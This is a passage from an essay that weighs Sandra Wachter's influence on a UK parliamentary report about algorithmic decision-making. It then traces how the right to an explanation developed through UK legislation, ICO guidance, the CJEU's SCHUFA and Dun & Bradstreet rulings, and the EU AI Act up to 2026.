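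The committee also regretted that the Data Protection Bill required organisations to notify people of automated decisions only when the law required or authorised those decisions. It did not mention that the Bill was limited in this way because it was filling the gap Wachter had described at Q52. Article 22(3) of the GDPR already gave safeguards for decisions based on a contract or consent. However, the committee's concern about notice was reasonable, because the GDPR did not require a written notice after each of those decisions.

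In paragraph 76 the committee credited the worry about rubber-stamping to the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, University College London (UCL) and Kate Bowers, a professor at UCL. That was fair, because Wachter had made a different point at Q76, that people lose the safeguards even when the human involvement is real. A regulator can treat a token check as no check, but that does not help a defendant whose judge has carefully weighed an algorithm's risk score.

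The "grey area" that concerned the committee in paragraph 90 covers only superficial review. The committee did not mention Wachter's proposal to protect people from "predominantly" automated decisions. It recorded in paragraph 65 that UCL wanted the right to explanation to cover "semi-automated" decisions, but it made no recommendation on this.

Paragraph 77 sets out the EU data protection regulators' proposed test, under which human input is meaningful if the people involved regularly change decisions and can do so without being penalised. Durham police told the committee that they were comparing their reoffending tool's results with decisions that officers made without it. That comparison shows how often the two match, but not whether an officer who has seen the tool's result ever overrules it, which is what the committee's chair had asked in November.

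Wachter told the committee that the meaning of "significant" in Article 22 would depend on the person. Being refused a loan may hardly matter to someone rich, but being refused a mortgage can change a person's life (Q62). The committee quoted her view that this was "a very complicated and unanswered question" and added the regulators' guidance, but did not discuss the question further.

The committee misreported another witness's view on consent. In paragraph 80, it gave Wachter's view that people need a short, understandable overview instead of hundreds of pages of terms and conditions. It then said that the solicitor Pavel Klimov thought "layered notices", which put the main points first and the details behind a click, could be helpful. But Klimov had said at Q65 that a layered approach "does not resolve the issue". Anyone who read only the report would think that he and Wachter had agreed.

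### Standards, audits and the watchdog

The committee's report gave Wachter's remark about standards a different meaning. At Q84 she was discussing liability, and wanted coding standards so that a court could tell whether a developer had been negligent. The committee opened a passage on "principles and codes" with the remark, alongside ethical commitments such as those of the Partnership on AI, a group founded by large technology companies. A promise to respect people's interests would not help a court decide whether a programmer had tested a system properly. The committee discussed strict liability separately, in paragraph 47, and made no recommendation about it.

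The committee was more favourable to audits. It quoted the Institute on the "procedural record" that an audit creates, then described how an audit might work. The Centre for Intelligent Sensing, a research group, had suggested giving a system details of fictitious people, changing those details and watching how the results change. In paragraph 56 the committee said that audits, codes, certification and ethics boards should all play a part in tackling bias. It wanted the government to "immediately" ask the new Centre which of them to prioritise.

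The committee did not adopt the Institute's proposal for an AI watchdog. It quoted the proposal in paragraph 96, after citing several witnesses who preferred to leave algorithms to each industry's regulator. One of them, the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, did not think the UK needed "an AI regulator". In paragraph 97 the committee asked the Centre and the ICO to review how well the main industry regulators were overseeing algorithms and to guide them in doing more. It also asked the ICO to assess whether it needed greater powers where an industry regulator did not treat the subject as a priority.

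Wachter's oral evidence was closer to this outcome than ALG0031 was. She had told the MPs that a single solution for every industry was "probably not possible" (Q63). She had suggested that one body could agree on general principles, which would then apply differently under each sector's laws (Q64). She had also named the ICO as a body that might investigate suspicious code.

The ICO gained some of the powers the Institute had wanted for a watchdog, though not because of the Institute. The GDPR allowed it to carry out audits and enter premises. The government then amended the Data Protection Bill so that courts could force organisations to hand over information, after the ICO had needed a High Court warrant to obtain Cambridge Analytica's data. But the ICO was still a data protection regulator. The geographer Louise Amoore had told the MPs that, on an earlier visit to a border-targeting centre,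 the ICO could ask how officials used personal data but not how they analysed it (Q27). Relying on industry regulators also leaves gaps, since recruitment, one of the Institute's examples, has no equivalent of the financial regulator that supervises lenders.

### How much influence Wachter had

The committee's change of mind about the law is the strongest evidence of influence, but even there it cited the Institute's submission rather than Wachter's answer at Q56, which made the same point. Her research also reached the MPs through *The use of algorithms in decision making* (2017), in which the Royal Statistical Society quoted her paper's doubts about whether the right existed and asked the UK to develop one as it adopted the GDPR.

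UCL and the Alan Turing Institute also asked for a right to explanation, so the committee would probably have supported the idea without her evidence. The Turing's submission may not have been entirely independent of Wachter's work, since she held a fellowship there. The Royal Statistical Society also argued that Parliament could not set transparency standards in law, because algorithms and their uses vary too much. It wanted an ethics council with no regulatory function, and the Centre was much closer to that than to the Institute's watchdog.

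Wachter cannot take much credit for the Centre either, although she had supported an advisory body. The previous committee had called for a data ethics council in 2016, and the government had since promised £9 million for the Centre.

The committee credited other witnesses with several points that Wachter had also made. Amoore explained that a postcode can stand in for race (39), and Adrian Weller of the Turing asked for more diverse development teams (43). The committee quoted Denham on impact assessments (85), which Wachter had called "a very sensible approach". Denham did not want to press organisations to publish the assessments, but the committee recommended encouraging publication (92). The committee did not recommend Wachter's more unusual proposal, a new definition of personal data.

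Wachter had a limited influence on the report. She and the Institute helped the committee describe the law more accurately, and she gave it a practical idea that it reported but did not adopt. No recommendation clearly depended on her evidence alone.

The University of Oxford gives Wachter more credit in *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*. It prepared this statement for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that rewards universities for the effects of their research outside academia. The statement says that her 2017 paper "informed" the inquiry and that the committee devoted "an entire section" of the report to the right to explanation, citing her evidence. That section is six paragraphs long and names her in one. The statement also lists the written evidence (ALG0031) as Wachter's, whereas the House of Commons Science and Technology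 Committee lists it under the Institute's name.

The statement says that Wachter testified to the Lords committee on artificial intelligence on 31 October 2017, and that the Lords "subsequently" put forward amendments to the Data Protection Bill demanding a right to explanation. It identifies four that "directly speak to" her research and acknowledges that they were later dropped. But the University of Oxford dates the list of amendments 24 October, a week before she testified. If both dates are right, her testimony cannot have prompted the amendments, although her paper, online since December 2016, could have.

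## What became of the recommendations and the legal claim, 2018 to 2026

The government's reply came out on 10 September 2018 as the committee's Sixth Special Report, according to UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making inquiry*. It contained no plan for a legal right to explanation. Civil Service World's *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'* reported that ministers expected the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to keep "reviewing the adequacy of existing regulatory frameworks". They did not take up the committee's request for ways to challenge algorithmic decisions, and gave no reason. They also did not take up the proposal for a "ministerial champion" to oversee departments' use of algorithms.

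The committee had also asked the government to publish a list of its most significant algorithms. UKAuthority's *Government swerves MPs' call for algorithm list* pointed out that the government neither agreed nor refused. The government cited its new Data Ethics Framework, which encouraged officials to work "in the open where possible", and promised to say more in a future National Data Strategy.

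Computer Weekly's *Government positive to Science and Technology Committee's report on algorithms* (2018) called the reply "overwhelmingly positive". That is fair for data sharing and the new Centre, but not for individual rights. Norman Lamb, the committee's chair, found the response on the list and the champion "disappointing". He said in Civil Service World's *Science committee chair seeks clarity on ICO's role in algorithms oversight* that he had written to the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, to ask for her view on a right to explanation.

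The committee eventually got something close to its list. In November 2021 the government announced a standard form on which public bodies could describe their algorithms. The ministerial statement in Hansard (2021) named the Oxford Internet Institute among the organisations that had called for more transparency. In 2024 the government required all its departments to use the form, as UKAuthority's *Whitehall departments to conform to algorithm transparency standard* reported. The completed forms describe how and why a department uses an algorithm, but a person who has been turned down cannot learn the reason from them.

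In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. This guidance covered how organisations could explain individual results as well as systems, but it created no new legal duty. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation concentrated on bias in recruitment, finance, policing and local government.

### How UK law changed

Section 14 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* covered solely automated decisions that the law required or authorised. The controller had to notify the person in writing as soon as was reasonably practicable. The person then had one month to ask for reconsideration or for a new decision that was not solely automated. The controller had to consider any relevant information the person sent, comply with the request, and report the outcome in writing.

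This was close to what Wachter had welcomed in the Lords amendments, but section 14 did not require the controller to give reasons. If a council used a legal power to automatically refuse housing to the mother whose children it had miscounted, she could send it more information and ask it to reconsider, but she would have to guess where the mistake was.

Parliament rewrote the rules on automated decision-making in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explained in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that it does not apply to earlier decisions.

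| Significant, solely automated decisions | Before 5 February 2026 | Since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using ordinary personal data | Needed a contract, legal authority or explicit consent | Can rest on almost any lawful ground for using data |
| Using sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | Needed explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Need explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority |
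| Telling the person about the decision | Section 14 required written notice if the law required or authorised the decision | Controllers must provide "information about decisions" in every case |
| Giving reasons | Not among the listed safeguards | Not among the listed safeguards |

Controllers can use any lawful ground for automated decisions except "recognised legitimate interest", a set of pre-approved public-interest purposes. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A lender, for example, no longer has to get the applicant's explicit consent or show that the decision is necessary for a contract. This goes further than Pavel Klimov suggested to the MPs.

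Article 22C improves on the old law in one respect, because the duty to notify people now also covers decisions based on a contract or consent. This answers the committee's complaint about notice. People can also make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. But the "information about decisions" it requires could mean little more than telling someone that a computer made the decision. Peers had failed to get a right to explanation into the 2018 Act, and the 2025 Act does not list one either.

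Ministers could still require further safeguards without another Act, because Article 22D lets them do so through regulations if both Houses of Parliament approve. They can also use regulations to declare that a particular kind of human check does or does not count as meaningful, which could narrow people's protection.

Under separate rules, the police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect might therefore never learn that the first decision was automated.

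### What counts as human involvement

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further.

Under the regulator's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person reviewing a decision should understand the system, look at the relevant data and have the authority to change the outcome. They should review the decision about each person before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

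These tests address the rubber-stamping that worried the committee. Had they applied to Durham police's reoffending tool, it would have mattered whether officers really could depart from its advice. They do not solve the problem Wachter raised at Q76, because Article 22C gives no right to contest a decision in which a human was meaningfully involved.

The draft also suggests that a system is not making a decision when it merely applies a simple rule that a human has already set. The ICO's example, a shop that accepts only certain payment cards, is fairly harmless, but a lender might argue that the same reasoning covers a fixed minimum income. An applicant whose income the lender had recorded wrongly could then lose the safeguards, even though a simple rule is the easiest kind to explain. The ICO probably did not intend this, since its own list of significant effects includes the automatic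 refusal of online credit.

The ICO closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May (ICO, 2026). On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In mid-November the contents page of the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The regulator was also preparing a statutory code on the subject, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

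### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, the agency whose scoring formula Germany's Federal Court of Justice had protected in 2014. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court called OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose her data and erase entries she believed were wrong.

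SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its clients chose whether to lend. The data protection authority in Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. The German court had found that a bank refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that "decision" has a broad meaning, and that a narrower one would leave OQ without protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

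The judges also called Article 22 "a prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not anyone objects. This confirms what Wachter told the MPs at Q65 and contradicts the committee, which described the article as an opt-out.

The SCHUFA ruling counts against the narrow view of "solely", which excludes software that only prepares a decision for a human. Under the ruling, a credit score can fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee formally makes the final decision. This weakens the 2014 German judgment as a precedent, because that judgment rested partly on the narrow view.

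The Court did not say how often a bank would have to depart from the score before it stopped drawing "strongly" on it. It is also unclear whether the Court's reasoning covers a bank that calculates its own scores, because such a bank has the information the applicant needs.

On the narrower question of Article 22's wording, the judgment is consistent with Wachter's position. The CJEU took several of the safeguards that national law must provide from recital 71, and listed the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the decision. It did not include the explanation that the recital also mentions.

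### Dun & Bradstreet: a right to explanation after all

The CJEU answered the larger question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and the agency claimed trade secrecy.

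An Austrian court ruled for CK in 2019, but she had to go back to court to enforce the judgment. The agency had told her only that it gave "equal weighting" to certain facts about her, and had supplied a score that suggested very good credit, which did not fit with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed to see the data used, the formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's account.

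The dispute was therefore about the meaning of "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase in Article 15 that Wachter and her critics had argued over since 2017. The CJEU compared different language versions and found that "meaningful" could mean useful, important or understandable, and that these meanings were complementary. The "logic" could include the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to CK's data.

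The judges' decisive step was to link Article 15 to Article 22(3). They reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision or put their point of view unless they first understand the reasons for it. Citing recital 71 in support, they concluded that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and the result it produced for them.

The CJEU's ruling overturns the broad claim in the title of Wachter's 2017 paper. The court relied on Article 15, an approach she and her colleagues had called "plausible (but unlikely)". Its reasoning about purpose is close to Selbst and Powles's, and it used the recital much as Malgieri and Comandé had proposed.

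The Court did not answer every opposing argument. It did not discuss the negotiators' decision to leave an explanation out of Article 22. It treated Articles 13, 14 and 15 as parts of a whole, but did not explain how the same words could cover only the system in a notice sent before any decision, but also cover the result after one. The best answer is probably that controllers have to explain whatever exists at the time, which after a decision includes the result.

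Wachter had told the MPs that people need reasons to use their right to contest (Q56). This point held up much better than her reading of Article 15, and it became the main ground for recognising the right she had said was missing. Some of the limits she described also remain. The ruling applies to decisions that are solely automated, so a controller can still try to avoid it by showing that a human was meaningfully involved.

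### Secrets and counterfactuals in the ruling

The CJEU rejected the Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that relies on secrecy must now give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. This resembles the trusted third party that Wachter suggested at Q73. The company no longer decides what to withhold, but the applicant may have to wait for further proceedings.

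Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, warned that this balancing could hinder accountability and argued that trade secrets should justify refusing an explanation only in exceptional cases. *Dun & Bradstreet: A Pyrrhic Victory for the Contestation of AI under the GDPR* objects to the burden of the procedure and the lack of technical detail. The judges had held that a company cannot meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step, because few people would understand either.

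That is a sensible minimum for CK, but it would be a poor reason to withhold the formula from an expert helping her. In her case the company's simple account was apparently wrong. The Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the actual result but did not adopt the expert's list, which would have made the explanation much easier to check.

The judges said that, for profiling like this, it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanation Wachter had described to the MPs, although the judgment does not cite her. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would be sufficient.

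The expert's examples of CK's data included her address, date of birth and sex. Dun & Bradstreet might truthfully tell her that she would have got the contract at another address, without disclosing that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

### What the rulings mean in the UK

Both judgments came after the UK had left the EU's legal system. Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, British courts are not bound by CJEU decisions made after 2020, though they may take them into account.

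In SCHUFA, the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition. That reading is now of little use to a British applicant, because Parliament has replaced that rule for most data. The Court's broad view of what counts as a decision could still help, because the 2025 Act does not settle whether a credit agency makes a decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on.

The CJEU's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet may prove more useful. The UK kept its own version of the right of access in Article 15, and Article 22C still lets people contest automated decisions. A British judge could reason, as the CJEU did, that people need an explanation to contest a decision. A company could reply that Parliament rewrote the safeguards after the ruling and still chose the vague phrase "information about decisions". Until a British court decides, the claim that UK law contains no clear right to an explanation remains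 defensible.

### The AI Act and the future of Article 22

The EU created a separate right to explanation in Article 86 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024. It covers decisions an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

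Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can help someone whose employer or bank seriously considered an AI system's advice. Wachter wanted to close roughly this gap by covering "predominantly" automated decisions. But Article 86 applies only to listed uses of AI, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The duty to explain also falls on the organisation using the system. A bank that buys in a score may not know enough to explain it well, a difficulty the CJEU had recognised in SCHUFA.

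Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU's institutions agreed new dates for the high-risk rules, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives them as 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as credit and recruitment, and 2 August 2028.

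According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, the agreement also set fixed dates for Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system on them. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so it is less clear that the delay covers it. Anyone who invoked Article 86 in December 2026 could expect the organisation to argue that the system did not yet legally count as high-risk.

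In November 2025, the European Commission had also proposed changing the GDPR itself. Its version of Article 22 would have allowed an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would have settled a question the GDPR had left open, in favour of businesses.

Member states resisted the proposed changes. The Council's presidency circulated a compromise in February 2026 (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft of the first compromise no longer contained the change to Article 22. In April the Council also left out a proposed change that would have narrowed the definition of personal data, which Wachter had wanted to widen.

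By June the AI and data parts of the EU's Digital Omnibus package had "diverged sharply" (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026), and only the AI part had a provisional deal. In October Article 22 still restricted automated decisions in the EU. Rijo (2026) linked the article to an €825 million fine against Uber in *Explaining automated decision-making*.
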